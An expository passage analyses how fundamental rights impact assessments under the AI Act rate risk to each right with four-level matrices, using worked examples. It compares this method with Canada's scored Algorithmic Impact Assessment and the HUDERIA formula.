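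Involving rightsholders has a practical benefit. A data scientist may see a gap in someone's employment record as missing data, while a seasonal worker can explain that it happens every winter. Lasek-Markey and Hogan also give a reason of principle, drawing on earlier work on human rights impact assessments in which taking part can matter as much as the result. On this view, affected people need enough information and support to influence the assessment, and they should be involved at every stage, not only in a single meeting after the organisation has chosen its system.

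The AI Act does not require deployers to involve affected people. Parliament proposed a compulsory consultation with six weeks for replies, but negotiators dropped it, and Mantelero notes that under the preamble deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from a Spanish consumer federation, criticises the minimal procedural safeguards in the final article and calls for active participation. The Dutch form does not require active involvement either, although the team must state how affected people can have their say and whether it actively involves them.

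Even a willing deployer may not know whom to invite. Patients and people with disabilities often have associations that can speak for them. But an algorithm can create new groups, and Mantelero says it is difficult to find representatives for them. For example, a model might treat people differently because they moved house twice in three years and usually shop at night. These people do not know that they have anything in common, so they have no association to speak for them.

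Parliament's plan would have eased the problem somewhat, because equality bodies and consumer agencies can comment on behalf of people who have not organised themselves. But these bodies may also not recognise a group that exists only in the model. A deployer could run the system on test data, see whom it treats differently and interview some of them, but only once a working model exists. The Dutch organisations were still looking for ways to involve affected groups, and Blijden and colleagues recommend further research into how to do this and when it is useful.

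## Rating each right on the four-level scale

Once a team has listed the rights at stake, it rates them one at a time. Rijo reports that the research note uses four factors for each right: how probable the harm is, how much of the group at risk it could reach, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to reverse.

*Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Catalonia, sets out the same author's method in more detail, with definitions of every level and the matrices that combine them. The Catalan data protection authority led the project, which tested the method on real AI systems. Participants included universities, health bodies, a city council and a bank. The definitions and matrices below come from the guide's Croatian edition, and the research note may word its levels differently.

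### The procedure

A risk matrix is a table with one variable along the top and another down the side. The cell where two levels meet gives the combined level. The method uses three such matrices:

1. Take one right from the list.
2. Rate the probability of harm to that right, and the exposure.
3. Combine these two ratings in the first matrix to get the likelihood.
4. Rate the gravity of the harm, and the effort needed to overcome it.
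5. Combine these two ratings in the second matrix to get the severity.
6. Combine likelihood and severity in the third matrix. The result is the level for that right.
7. Record the ratings and the reasons for them, then start again with the next right.

Each matrix is a function that takes two levels and returns one. The level for a right is h(f(P, E), g(G, F)), where f, g and h are the three matrices and P, E, G and F are probability, exposure, gravity and effort. Four variables with four levels each can combine in 256 ways, but there are only four possible results. Two systems can therefore both be rated high for different reasons, which are visible only in the underlying ratings. The guide's recording table has a column for each of the four variables, as well as for likelihood, severity and a description of the impact.

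The lowest level on the scale is "low" because Mantelero and colleagues assume, as risk theory generally does, that risk is never zero. If the system clearly cannot harm anyone, the team should have found this out while scoping the assessment and does not need to rate anything.

### Probability and exposure

The guide defines the two components of likelihood as follows:

| Level | Probability | Exposure |
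|---|---|---|
| Low | Harm is unlikely or very unlikely | Harm could reach few or very few of the identified rightsholders |
| Medium | Harm may occur | Harm could reach some of the identified group |
| High | Harm is likely | Harm could reach most of the identified group |
| Very high | Harm is very likely | Harm could reach almost the whole identified group |

These levels have no percentages. The definitions also leave open whether probability means the chance that a particular person suffers harm or the chance that anyone does. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 2% of applicants. Each applicant is unlikely to suffer harm, but 5,000 applications would lead to about 100 wrongful refusals. The first reading suits the method better, since exposure already covers how many people the harm could reach. But a team that doesn't record which reading it chose may confuse its reviewers.

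The Croatian edition uses one word, *vjerojatnost*, for both probability and likelihood, which makes the two harder to tell apart. The English form from DPD en xarxa uses separate terms, "probability" and "likelihood of harm occurring".

To rate exposure, the team first has to decide which group to measure against. Mantelero's 2024 paper gives the example of a system that grants aid to families with three or more children. The relevant group is those families, because nobody else is exposed to the system's decisions. In a hypothetical region with 400,000 families, 20,000 have three or more children. If a fault could cause 12,000 of them to lose their aid, it could affect 60% of the group, and exposure is high. Measured against all families in the region, the figure would be 3%, and exposure would look negligible. Almost any specialised system would have low exposure by that standard, even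 if it failed nearly everyone who depended on it.

Measuring exposure as a share can understate how widely a very large system could cause harm. A fault that could harm 2% of ten million users would probably count as low exposure, even though that is 200,000 people.

The definitions of exposure also make discrimination hard to rate, because it affects only part of a group, often a small one. If a system disadvantages every member of a minority that makes up 3% of applicants, exposure would probably be rated low under these definitions. If the team notices the problem, it can partly make up for it when rating gravity, since under the guide assessors should consider whether the people affected are vulnerable or dependent on the service.

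### Gravity and effort

The guide defines the two components of severity in a similar way:

| Level | Gravity | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Low | People may suffer only minor harm in exercising their rights and freedoms | People can overcome the harm without any problem (time spent correcting information, annoyance, irritation) |
| Medium | People may suffer significant harm | People can overcome the harm despite some difficulties (extra costs, fear, stress, minor physical ailments) |
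| High | People may suffer serious harm | People can overcome the harm, but with serious difficulties (financial loss, damage to property, worsening health) |
| Very high | People may suffer serious or even irreversible harm | People cannot overcome the harm (long-term psychological or physical illness, death) |

The examples in the last column mostly concern money, stress and illness, so they work well for a patient who receives the wrong treatment or a tenant who loses a deposit. They are less useful for freedom of thought, where the harm may be that a child gradually hears a narrower range of ideas, without anyone losing money or falling ill.

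The gravity and effort scales also overlap at their highest level. An irreversible harm fits very high gravity, and because people cannot overcome it, it also fits very high effort. Mantelero and colleagues describe a matrix as combining two independent variables, but here the team counts one fact twice. Double counting is cautious, so it is unlikely to hurt rightsholders, but it makes the severity rating look better supported than it is.

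### The matrices

The guide's likelihood matrix has probability along the top and exposure down the side. L, M, H and VH stand for the four levels:

| Exposure | Probability: low | Probability: medium | Probability: high | Probability: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | L | L/M | L/H | L/VH |
| **Medium** | M/L | M | M/H | M/VH |
| **High** | H/L | H/M | H | H/VH |
| **Very high** | VH/L | VH/M | VH/H | VH |

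The severity matrix has gravity along the top and effort down the side:

| Effort | Gravity: low | Gravity: medium | Gravity: high | Gravity: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | L | L/M | L/H | L/VH |
| **Medium** | M/L | M | M/H | M/VH |
| **High** | H/L | H/M | H | H/VH |
| **Very high** | VH/L | VH/M | VH/H | VH |

A pair such as M/H only repeats the two ratings that meet in that cell, with the row's rating first. The guide shows the resulting level by colour, so a plain-text copy of either matrix omits the result for twelve of the sixteen cells. The third matrix, which combines likelihood and severity, has only colours in its cells, so they would be blank in plain text.

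A worked example by the same author settles some of the cells. Mantelero (2022), in *Beyond Data*, a set of slides for a symposium at the University of Oslo, rated an internet-connected doll that talks with children. The doll picks its answers from more than 8,000 prepared lines and records what the child says. The ratings for three groups of rights were:

| Right | Probability | Exposure | Likelihood | Gravity | Effort | Severity | Result |
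|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | High | Very high | Very high | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Freedom of thought and parental guidance | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Psychological and physical safety | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

For privacy, exposure is very high because every child who uses the doll talks to it, largely without supervision. Gravity is high because the users are young and may reveal sensitive things. Effort is only medium because parents can supervise the conversations and have recordings deleted. For safety, the main worry is that a stranger could hack the doll and speak through it, but exposure is low because children mostly play with the doll in safe places. A team therefore has to rate exposure separately for each harm, even when the same children are affected.

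The mixed cells don't follow a simple rule, such as always taking the higher or lower of the two levels. For privacy, high and very high combine to give a very high likelihood, which is the higher level, but high gravity and medium effort give medium severity, which is the lower. In the last step, very high and medium give high, which is between the two. An assessor without the cell colours therefore can't reconstruct them by rule of thumb, and the 2025 guide may have coloured some cells differently from the 2022 example.

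In the 2024 paper, Mantelero allows teams to tailor the matrices to the context. A hospital might decide, for instance, that very high gravity always means very high severity, no matter how easily patients could obtain redress. This is sensible as long as the team settles the matrix before it starts rating. A team that adjusts the cells afterwards can get almost any result it wants. Results from different matrices are also hard to compare.

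### What a rating rests on

For likelihood, Mantelero and colleagues tell assessors to look first at past cases in comparable situations. Assessors can also analyse or simulate how people might use the system. A benefits office could collect complaints about a similar system in another region. It could also run last year's applications through the new model and compare the results with its staff's decisions. It could use a scenario to cover what neither source shows, such as a week in September when applications triple and clerks stop checking refusals.

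Past cases are most needed for really new systems, but few exist for them. Simulation results depend on the test data. If the data comes from last year's applicants and hardly any were disabled parents, a simulation that finds no problems is weak evidence of how the model will treat disabled parents.

The same kinds of evidence support a severity rating, but judging gravity takes more legal analysis, and the team has to consult the case law on the right and the laws that protect it. According to the guide, lawyers usually judge the gravity of an interference by its intensity, its consequences and how long it lasts, and intensity depends on how important the protected interest is. Losing a place at a preferred nursery for a month and losing custody of a child both affect family life, but no court would treat them as equally grave. Case law has gaps because it covers only the harms that someone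 brought to court.

According to the guide, only experts can do the rating, though affected people and other stakeholders can help. In the Catalan project, an in-house specialist, usually the data protection officer, made a first analysis and discussed it with an expert in the method. Experts from all the participating organisations then reviewed it as a group, and the organisation's own specialists did a final review.

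Mantelero and colleagues report that people with suitable experience could complete a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each. This is encouraging, but the researchers were evaluating their own method, and one of its experts helped the teams. Some of the Dutch organisations described earlier needed far longer to fill in a different form.

### A full rating: aid for large families

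The following illustration takes Mantelero's family-aid system and the right to non-discrimination. The figures and ratings are invented.

The region with 20,000 large families wants a model to check applications for aid. The model counts a family's children from their birth certificates, but sometimes misses a child whose certificate comes from abroad. A family with three children may then appear to have two and be refused aid. Of the 20,000 families, 3,000 have at least one foreign certificate.

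**Probability.** In a trial on old applications, the model miscounted the children in 6% of families with foreign certificates and 1% of other families. Clerks would catch some of these mistakes before a letter went out. The team decides that the harm may occur and rates its probability as medium.

The fault could affect 3,000 of the 20,000 families, or 15%. That fits "some of the identified group", so exposure is medium. Combined with the other medium rating, this gives a medium likelihood.

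**Gravity.** The refusals fall mainly on families with roots abroad, and the law prohibits discrimination based on ethnic origin. Refused families also go without the money for months. The team's lawyer considers this serious, and the team rates gravity high.

**Effort.** Effort is medium because the family can appeal and receive the arrears, but first has to pay for a certified translation and put up with the stress of the dispute. As in the doll example, high gravity and medium effort give medium severity.

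Medium likelihood and medium severity give a final level of medium for non-discrimination.

If the team had measured exposure against all 400,000 families in the region, the 3,000 families would make up less than 1%. Exposure would then be low, which would make likelihood low too. The final level would still be medium, because low likelihood and medium severity also give medium.

The same mistake does change the result if the harm is milder. Imagine that the model refuses nobody and only sends doubtful applications to a clerk, so that families with foreign certificates wait a week longer and then receive a backdated payment. The team rates both gravity and effort low:

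| | Refusal | Refusal, exposure measured against all families | Delay | Delay, exposure measured against all families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Exposure | Medium | **Low** | Medium | **Low** |
| Likelihood | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Gravity | High | High | Low | Low |
| Effort | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Severity | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
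| **Result** | **Medium** | **Medium** | **Medium** | **Low** |

These outcomes assume that the matrices work as they did for the doll. A refusal linked to a family's origin and a week's delay are both rated medium, though few of the families would think them equally bad. The final level is too coarse to show the difference, so readers have to check the gravity row to see how bad each harm is.

Mantelero and colleagues say that a small effect on one right cannot compensate for a large effect on another. Within a single right, however, a fairly easy remedy can lower a serious harm from high to medium, as in the refusal case. The lower rating has some justification, because people who can get their money back are better off than people who can't, but paying the arrears does not undo the discrimination. A team that objects to the lower rating for this reason could tailor the severity matrix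 so that the effort needed to remedy a harm can raise the level but never lower it.

Changing one input at a time is also a practical way to use the method. The guide suggests comparing a credit-scoring system's effect on non-discrimination before and after a change to the algorithm. When Mantelero re-rated the doll after design changes, probability fell from medium to low for both freedom of thought and safety. The final level fell to low for freedom of thought but stayed at medium for safety, because the likelihood for safety had been low from the start and a hacker could still do as much damage as before.

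### Why four levels

The guide lists 3×3, 4×4, 5×5, 5×4 and 6×4 as the most common sizes for risk matrices. The two sides need not match because an assessor may be able to distinguish more levels of one variable than of the other.

Mantelero and colleagues chose a four-by-four matrix mainly to stop assessors from defaulting to the middle rating. Scales of three or five levels have a midpoint that a team can choose when it is unsure or cannot agree. With four levels, the team has to decide whether the harm belongs in the lower or upper half.

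A six-level scale also has no midpoint, but it would divide the lower end more finely than necessary. The four-level scale is meant to reflect the AI Act's focus on high risks, so half of its levels are high and very high. More levels would also require finer distinctions than the evidence usually supports, so they would be unlikely to help a team that struggles to choose between medium and high.

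Using an even number of levels does not entirely remove the temptation to choose the middle, because the second of the four levels is still called medium and an undecided team may well choose it for its name. In the doll example, six of the twelve basic ratings are medium. That is a single case and each rating comes with a reason, but it suggests that reviewers should carefully check an assessment in which nearly every rating is medium.

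### Comparing rights on a radial graph

Once the team has rated every right, it needs to decide which to deal with first. In the 2024 paper, Mantelero displays the results on a radial graph. The team marks each right's level on its own spoke, with low nearest the centre. Lines between the marks form a shape that extends furthest towards the rights most at risk.

Mantelero's graph for the doll has three rings, for low, medium and high impact, since no right reached very high. Privacy is on the outer ring, and safety and freedom of thought are on the middle one, so privacy comes first. A second graph, drawn after the design changes, shows privacy and safety at medium and freedom of thought at low. A reader can quickly see from the two graphs that the changes reduced the impact on privacy and freedom of thought but not on safety.

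The slides number the rings 1, 2 and 3, but these numbers only label the levels and should not be added up. The table beside the graph still ends with a combined rating for all the rights, which moved from "M/H" to "M/L" after the changes. The 2025 guide rejects combined ratings and rates each right separately.

Even without a total, the graph can mislead people who judge it by the size of the shape. Suppose four rights are rated high, low, high and low, in that order, with low marked one unit from the centre and high marked three. The shape covers six square units. If the team moves the two high rights next to each other, it covers eight, a third more, although no rating has changed. This cannot happen with three rights, because every spoke is next to both of the others. On a graph with more spokes, only the position of each mark on its own spoke is meaningful.

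## Why the method uses words instead of scores

The research note does not allow a team to combine its ratings of different rights into a single figure, though someone will probably ask for one to show the board. Rijo reports that the note also rules out averaging across rights. Mantelero gave two independent reasons for this in the 2024 paper.

### Harm can be ranked but not measured

Mantelero points out that nobody can measure the discrimination a credit-scoring system causes as an exact number, the way a sensor measures temperature. Lawyers may agree that one interference with a right is worse than another, but they cannot say how many times worse. Harm to a right therefore belongs on an ordinal scale, whose levels have an order but no measured distance between them.

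Numbers on such a scale can cause problems when someone adds them up. Suppose two systems each affect two rights, and an assessor replaces the four levels with numbers. The assessor could use 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 1, 2, 4 and 8 if each level seems about twice as bad as the one below. Both sets keep the levels in order.

| | First right | Second right | Total using 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total using 1, 2, 4, 8 |
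|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | High | High | 6 | 8 |
| System B | Low | Very high | 5 | 9 |

System A looks worse with the first set of numbers, and System B looks worse with the second. The ratings give only the order of the levels, so they provide no basis for choosing between the two sets. Averages also depend on which numbers are assigned to the levels.

### Rights do not compensate for one another

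Social researchers often combine several indicators into one index. Mantelero accepts that a team could do this with rights, and could even merge the result with the provider's conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. The legal objection is that the law protects each right separately, so protecting one well cannot offset a violation of another. A credit-scoring system that rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin is unacceptable even if it protects their personal data well.

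Averaging would hide serious harms even if harm came in exact units. If the harm to non-discrimination measured 80 out of 100 and the harm to data protection measured 10, the average of 45 would be correct but would hide the discrimination. The argument that harm can't be measured exactly is separate, and it applies even to a system that affects only one right, where there is nothing to average. Lawyers do sometimes weigh competing rights against each other, but only after the team has rated each one.

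A team could avoid both objections by reporting the highest level that any right received. This summary depends only on the order of the levels and lets no right offset another. It is crude, though, because it doesn't distinguish a system with one high rating from a system with nine.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments must fill in a scored questionnaire when they automate administrative decisions. Answers about risk add up to a raw impact score, and answers about safeguards to a mitigation score. The result puts the system in one of four levels, from I (little to no impact) to IV (very high impact). Higher levels bring stricter requirements, for example on peer review and human involvement in decisions.

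In the version that Mantelero examined, a system could score up to 126 raw points, with at most 20 from the questions on rights and 44 from those on data management. The figure of 20 slightly understates the weight given to rights, because some questions in other sections also deal with disability, vulnerability and privacy. Still, a system that scored the maximum on rights and nothing elsewhere would reach only 16% of the total, which falls within Level I (up to 25%). No real system would score like that, but the example shows how a total can hide a serious effect on rights.

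Mantelero also found unexplained weights. For example, a project gained three points if its clients were particularly vulnerable but four if it created or worsened barriers for people with disabilities, although disability is itself a form of vulnerability.

The tool has grown since then. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, lists 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions. An earlier version of the page listed 51 and 34.

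| Section of the raw score | Maximum in Mantelero's count | Maximum in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 22 |
| Impact | 42 | 52 |
| Data | 44 | 55 |
| All sections | 126 | 169 |

The impact section, which contains the questions on rights, is now worth more points but a slightly smaller share of the total, down from 33% to 31%. The guidance gives no separate figure for rights, so nothing in it corresponds directly to Mantelero's 20 points.

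The deduction for mitigation has not changed. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the raw score stands. At 80% or more, the tool subtracts 15%. The maximum is now 77 points, so the threshold falls between 61 and 62. Take a benefits system with a raw score of 94:

| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the mitigation maximum | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Deduction from the raw score | None | 14.1 |
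| Current score | 94 | 79.9 |
| Share of the raw maximum | 55.6% | 47.3% |
| Matching level | III (high) | II (moderate) |

The guidance does not state outright that the level depends on the current score. If it does, one extra point moves the system down a level after the first 61 points changed nothing. Mantelero found no evidence for either the 80% or the 15% figure. The extra point could come from completing a privacy impact assessment, which counts as mitigation. A privacy measure would then lower a score that includes effects on equality, and Mantelero rejects this kind of compensation.

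Many systems never reach the threshold. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps process claims lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The current score stayed at 30, in Level I.

The guidance also requires a department that does not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is harder to defend than the deduction, because the less a department knows about its system, the safer the system appears. But the tool has the advantage of openness, because departments must publish their final results and outsiders can check how each score came about.

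### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, asked the Alan Turing Institute in London to design an assessment of AI's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, known as HUDERIA. The institute's proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), included a formula for a preliminary analysis:

risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

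Gravity runs from 1 (minor or moderate harm) to 4 (catastrophic harm), and likelihood runs from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely). The number of people affected adds 0.5 for up to 10,000, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more than a million. Severity is the sum of gravity and the number-of-people score, so its maximum is 6, compared with 4 for likelihood. An index of 5 or less is low, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

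Mantelero objects to the fixed headcounts. If a rare disease affects 5,000 people in a country and a health system's AI discriminates against all of them, they fall in the lowest band, although the harm reaches the whole group. The flaw is clearest when the AI serves only those patients, because the proposal takes the headcount from a question about everyone the system affects. Compare two invented systems that each expose 5,000 patients to serious harm:

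| | Rare disease | Common disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the system affects | 5,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Patients the fault could harm | 5,000 (100%) | 5,000 (0.4%) |
| Gravity (serious) | 2 | 2 |
| Number of people | 0.5 | 2 |
| Likelihood (possible) | 2 | 2 |
| **Risk index** | **4.5 (low)** | **6 (moderate)** |

The system for the rare disease gets the lower level, even though the fault could harm every patient with that disease. In Mantelero's method, exposure would be very high for the rare disease and low for the common one. But the lowest headcount does not always lead to the lowest level. If the harm to the 5,000 patients were critical (3) and likely (3), the index would be 6.5, which is high.

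Headcounts have one strength, since a share can make harm to 200,000 users of a very large system look minor. Assessors avoid both mistakes by recording the share and the number.

Adding the scores can also give a minor harm and a catastrophic one the same total. For a system that affects fewer than 10,000 people, a very likely minor harm scores 1 + 0.5 + 4 = 5.5. An unlikely catastrophic harm, a category that includes loss of life, scores 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5. However, under the proposal, a team that gets a moderate or high result from an unlikely harm must confirm with experts and stakeholders that the harm really is unlikely.

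The institute's researchers gave severity more weight because UN guidance calls it a "predominant factor" in human rights risk. Mantelero replies that this does not explain the six-to-four ratio. The gravity scale also ties seriousness to duration, so harm rated as serious is always temporary, even though serious harm can be irreversible.

The proposal used the index only as a first estimate, to help a team decide how much scrutiny and consultation a project needed. The full assessment came later and considered how far people could recover from the harm. The researchers did not add up the scores for different harms, and they based their general recommendations on the highest index. The formula therefore largely complies with the rule against compensation, although it breaks the rule against measuring harm.

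The Council of Europe dropped the formula in its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), which is not binding. Teams using it consider the seriousness, scope, reversibility and probability of each harm, and can combine the four using a qualitative, quantitative or mixed method. It defines exposure much as Mantelero does, as the proportion of a group that the system harms. The number of people still counts towards scope, but headcounts now appear only as unscored examples, from a charity's chatbot to an identity system for more than 50 million people.

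### Does the matrix hide arithmetic?

A risk matrix is a rule for combining ratings, so the method may still add scores in effect, with words in place of the numbers. The internet-connected doll from the previous section shows that this is possible. We can number the levels from 1 to 4, add likelihood to severity, and call a total of 2 low, 3 to 5 medium, and 6 or more high. Privacy then gets 4 + 2 = 6, which is high, while freedom of thought (2 + 1 = 3) and safety (1 + 2 = 3) are both medium. Mantelero gave the doll the same levels.

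Three results are too few to show that Mantelero was adding, because many other rules would fit them. But they show that a colour-coded table can behave just like a formula. Mantelero's vocabulary also suggests calculation. The 2024 paper uses the terms "risk quantification" and "risk index", and holds that the AI Act requires some degree of risk measurement.

The best argument for a matrix is that it needs less information than a formula. Experts can decide each cell separately, using only the order of the levels. A hospital that wants very high gravity to override everything else can colour those four cells accordingly, whereas a formula with equal steps between levels cannot produce that result without changing other cells too. Mantelero therefore warns against purely mathematical approaches to scaling and asks designers to explain how they combine the components.

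This defence works only if the experts considered each cell. A team that copies a standard colour pattern has accepted somebody else's trade-offs, perhaps without noticing. The matrix also still allows compensation within a single right, since the ban covers only compensation between different rights.

One clear advantage of numbers is that readers can check them. The Turing Institute's proposal gives a high-risk rating to a serious, likely harm that affects up to 10,000 people, but its own formula gives an index of 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate. Readers can find this mistake by using the formula, but they could not find a similar one in a matrix whose colours are missing.

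### Can a matrix misrank risks?

In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's wrong with risk matrices?* that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Suppose, for example, that a team rates a probability of up to 10% as low, the next band as medium, and a loss of up to €1,000 as low. As with the doll, a risk of low severity gets a low result if its likelihood is low and a medium result if its likelihood is medium.

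| | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A | 9% (low) | €950 (low) | €85.50 | Low |
| Fault B | 11% (medium) | €100 (low) | €11 | Medium |

Fault A has nearly eight times the expected loss of Fault B but gets the lower rating, because the matrix puts €100 and €950 in the same category but 9% and 11% in different ones. A team that used the matrix to set priorities would wrongly repair Fault B first.

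The Turing Institute's researchers knew of Cox's work. Their *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* responds that they had tested and calibrated the index to err on the side of caution, and that later discussion with rightsholders would make up for its coarseness. This answer is fair for a first estimate but much less so for a final rating.

A defender of Mantelero's method can instead answer that Cox's criticism assumes risk has a true size, such as expected loss in euros, against which a rating can be wrong. If harm to freedom of thought has no such size, nobody can prove that a matrix has ranked it correctly or incorrectly.

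The answer also does not apply to every part of the rating. Gravity may be hard to measure, but a team can count wrongful refusals in a trial and work out what share of a group a fault could affect. Mantelero therefore goes too far in concluding that none of the variables should use numerical values. It makes sense to write the figure beside the word, as in "medium (6% of families with foreign certificates)". A reviewer can then see how close the rating is to the next level, without any false precision about the right itself.

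### Would two teams agree?

A four-level scale hides small disagreements. Two experts who estimate a probability at 12% and 18% may both write "medium". It also magnifies disagreements near a boundary, where a difference of one percentage point can change the level. Vaguer definitions make the result depend more on who does the rating.

Mantelero recommends that assessors document the reliability of their evidence, the expertise behind the variables and how far the experts agreed. The 2024 paper does not test how often independent teams reach the same rating. It does report positive feedback at three meetings on the combination of variables. The meetings took place in Istanbul, Barcelona and Ankara between 2022 and 2024 and included people from industry, government and data protection authorities. The feedback suggests that people found the approach workable.

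The Catalan pilots also do not show whether different teams would reach the same result, because their group reviews tend to produce agreement without measuring it. A proper test would have several teams assess the same file independently, then compare their final levels and the four ratings behind each one. Without such evidence, a reader cannot tell how much a "high" level depends on the team rather than the system.

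Some researchers see this as a reason to automate the assessment. In *FRIA implementation model according to the AI Act*, Gatt, Caggiano and colleagues (2024) describe a prototype that would score the effects of AI used in courts. They argue that without a "quantifiable, automatic and objective" tool, assessors will make mistakes that lead to unexpected costs for people and companies. Lawyers on the project identify the rights and quantify the types and levels of violation, and engineers automate the measurement.

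Automation would always give the same answers the same score. But the lawyers would still have to decide beforehand how many points a violation is worth, and users of the tool are less likely to see that judgement. People can also answer the same questions differently. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported early criticism that Canada's impact score leaves room for interpretation, even though every department uses the same questionnaire.

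### Can anyone compare the results?

Mantelero lets teams tailor their matrices, so two banks could enter the same four ratings and reach different levels, and an authority with 200 assessments could not simply sort them and start with the worst. Mantelero replies that AI systems and their settings vary too much for one fixed matrix, and that teams must record every choice they make in designing their own. To be useful, the record would need to include the colour of every cell, the boundaries between levels, the group the team used to measure exposure, and the reasons for any departure from a standard matrix.

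Such a record makes a team accountable, because a reviewer can see whether an unusual matrix produced a convenient result. But to compare two banks' results, the reviewer would still have to run one bank's ratings through the other's matrix, which is possible for two assessments but slow for 200. A standard matrix for each sector, with written reasons for any change, would make comparison easier. Credit scoring is a good candidate, since banks use similar systems for similar decisions.

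Fixed scoring does not guarantee comparability over time either. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that Canada has revised its scoring algorithm, and that the team in charge calls the tool a work in progress. A raw score of 65 was 52% of the maximum in the version Mantelero counted and is 38% today. The questions have also changed, so the two percentages are hard to compare.

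### Should rights be treated as risks at all?

A more basic objection is that risk management is the wrong tool. A chemical plant is allowed to run with some risk of a leak because society wants its products. If assessors treat rights the same way, they may start asking how much discrimination is tolerable. The legal scholar Radu Mares asked in the title of a 2019 article whether risk-management methods were a "breakthrough or misalignment" for human rights.

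According to Mantelero, Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave argued in a 2022 article on data protection that processing that would clearly violate fundamental rights cannot lawfully go ahead, whatever an assessment concludes. They reserved impact assessments for cases where it is uncertain whether a violation would occur. On this view, a team that finds a clear violation should stop and has no use for a four-level scale.

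Mantelero accepts part of the objection. The AI Act allows some risk to remain in high-risk systems if it is "acceptable", an idea from product safety law. But Article 27 does not mention acceptability, and Mantelero argues that a high risk to a fundamental right cannot become acceptable merely because the system is useful or profitable. The assessment follows the procedure of risk management without its usual weighing of risks against benefits.

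Assessors also have a practical reason to estimate probability. A risk is an event that may or may not happen, unlike an interference with a right, which has already happened. Before a system is in use, assessors can deal only with possible harm, so they have to make some estimate of how likely it is. Without one, the team would have no way to decide which problem to work on first.

This answer is convincing when the harm may never happen, such as a stranger hacking the doll. It is weaker for errors that are rare for each person but certain to affect someone in a large group. A bank whose model wrongly refuses 2% of applicants knows before it starts that some people will be harmed, though not which ones. Calling the probability of harm low is misleading about the system as a whole, even though it is correct for each applicant.

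The method is also hard to reconcile with Mantelero's view of mitigation. According to a footnote in the 2024 paper, mitigating a risk to rights means making the harm less likely, because softening its consequences would accept some harm to the right. But the severity rating depends partly on how much effort people need to overcome the harm. A bank could therefore lower its rating for non-discrimination by making appeals quicker, even if its model kept refusing the same applicants.

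## Reducing the risk and deciding whether to proceed

Once the team has rated the risk to each right, it looks for measures to reduce the highest risks. It predicts what each measure will change, puts the measure in place, rates the risk again and compares the two ratings. Mantelero and colleagues treat this as a process that a team can repeat several times before the system is ready. The reasoning below comes from the 2024 paper and the Catalan guide, and the research note may differ in detail.

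In the 2024 paper, Mantelero expects assessors to show that their safeguards work, not just list them. A municipality, for example, can write that its staff will receive training on bias without knowing whether the training will prevent any wrong decisions. The Catalan team ties this to accountability, since an organisation can demonstrate that it has dealt with a risk only if it knows the level of risk before and after. Many organisations will have to learn how to do this. A December 2025 FRA report, based on interviews with providers, deployers and experts, found that many people working with high-risk systems do not know how to assess or mitigate the risks systematically.

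### The second rating

It helps to say which of the four variables a measure is supposed to change, because that determines what evidence the team needs. The region that wants a model to check aid for large families could consider these measures:

| Measure | Variable | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk counts the children by hand whenever a birth certificate comes from abroad | Probability | Fewer wrongful refusals when the team repeats its trial |
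| Files with foreign certificates bypass the model | Exposure | A log showing that these files reach a clerk directly |
| The region pays provisional aid during an appeal | Gravity | Families in a test run receive the money on time |
| Families no longer need a certified translation to appeal | Effort | Appeals cost less and end sooner |

A small pilot is a common safeguard, but it would not change the exposure rating. If the region starts with 2,000 families instead of 20,000, about 300 will have foreign certificates instead of 3,000. Far fewer families are then at risk, but the share is still 15%, so exposure stays at medium.

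Suppose the region chooses the hand count. Without it, the model miscounts the children in 180 of the 3,000 families, and routine checks catch 60 of these mistakes, which leaves 120 wrongful refusals. A second trial suggests that the hand count would cut this to 9. The region then considers dropping the certified translation as well. With the matrices used for the doll, the ratings for non-discrimination would be:

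| | First rating | With the hand count | With the hand count and easier appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Medium | **Low** | Low |
| Exposure | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Likelihood | Medium | **Low** | Low |
| Gravity | High | High | High |
| Effort | Medium | Medium | **Low** |
| Severity | Medium | Medium | **Low** |
| **Result** | **Medium** | **Medium** | **Low** |

The doll example does not show the result of combining high gravity with low effort, so the last column assumes a matrix in which an easy remedy outweighs a serious harm. Under that assumption, the measure that prevents 111 wrongful refusals does not change the final level, while the measure that prevents none reduces it to low. The team should therefore report the number of wrongful refusals alongside the level.

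The guide's tables have columns for the remaining likelihood, severity and overall impact, but none for the four variables behind them or for the evidence. A reviewer would see severity fall from medium to low but could not tell whether the region had made the harm milder or had only simplified the appeal.

### Does an easier remedy count as mitigation?

On the strict view in Mantelero's footnote, only measures that make harm less likely count as mitigation. The easier appeal doesn't count, because the nine families have still been discriminated against even if they get their money back within a week.

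The Catalan guide nonetheless has teams rate severity again after taking measures. If measures could reduce only likelihood, the second severity rating would always match the first.

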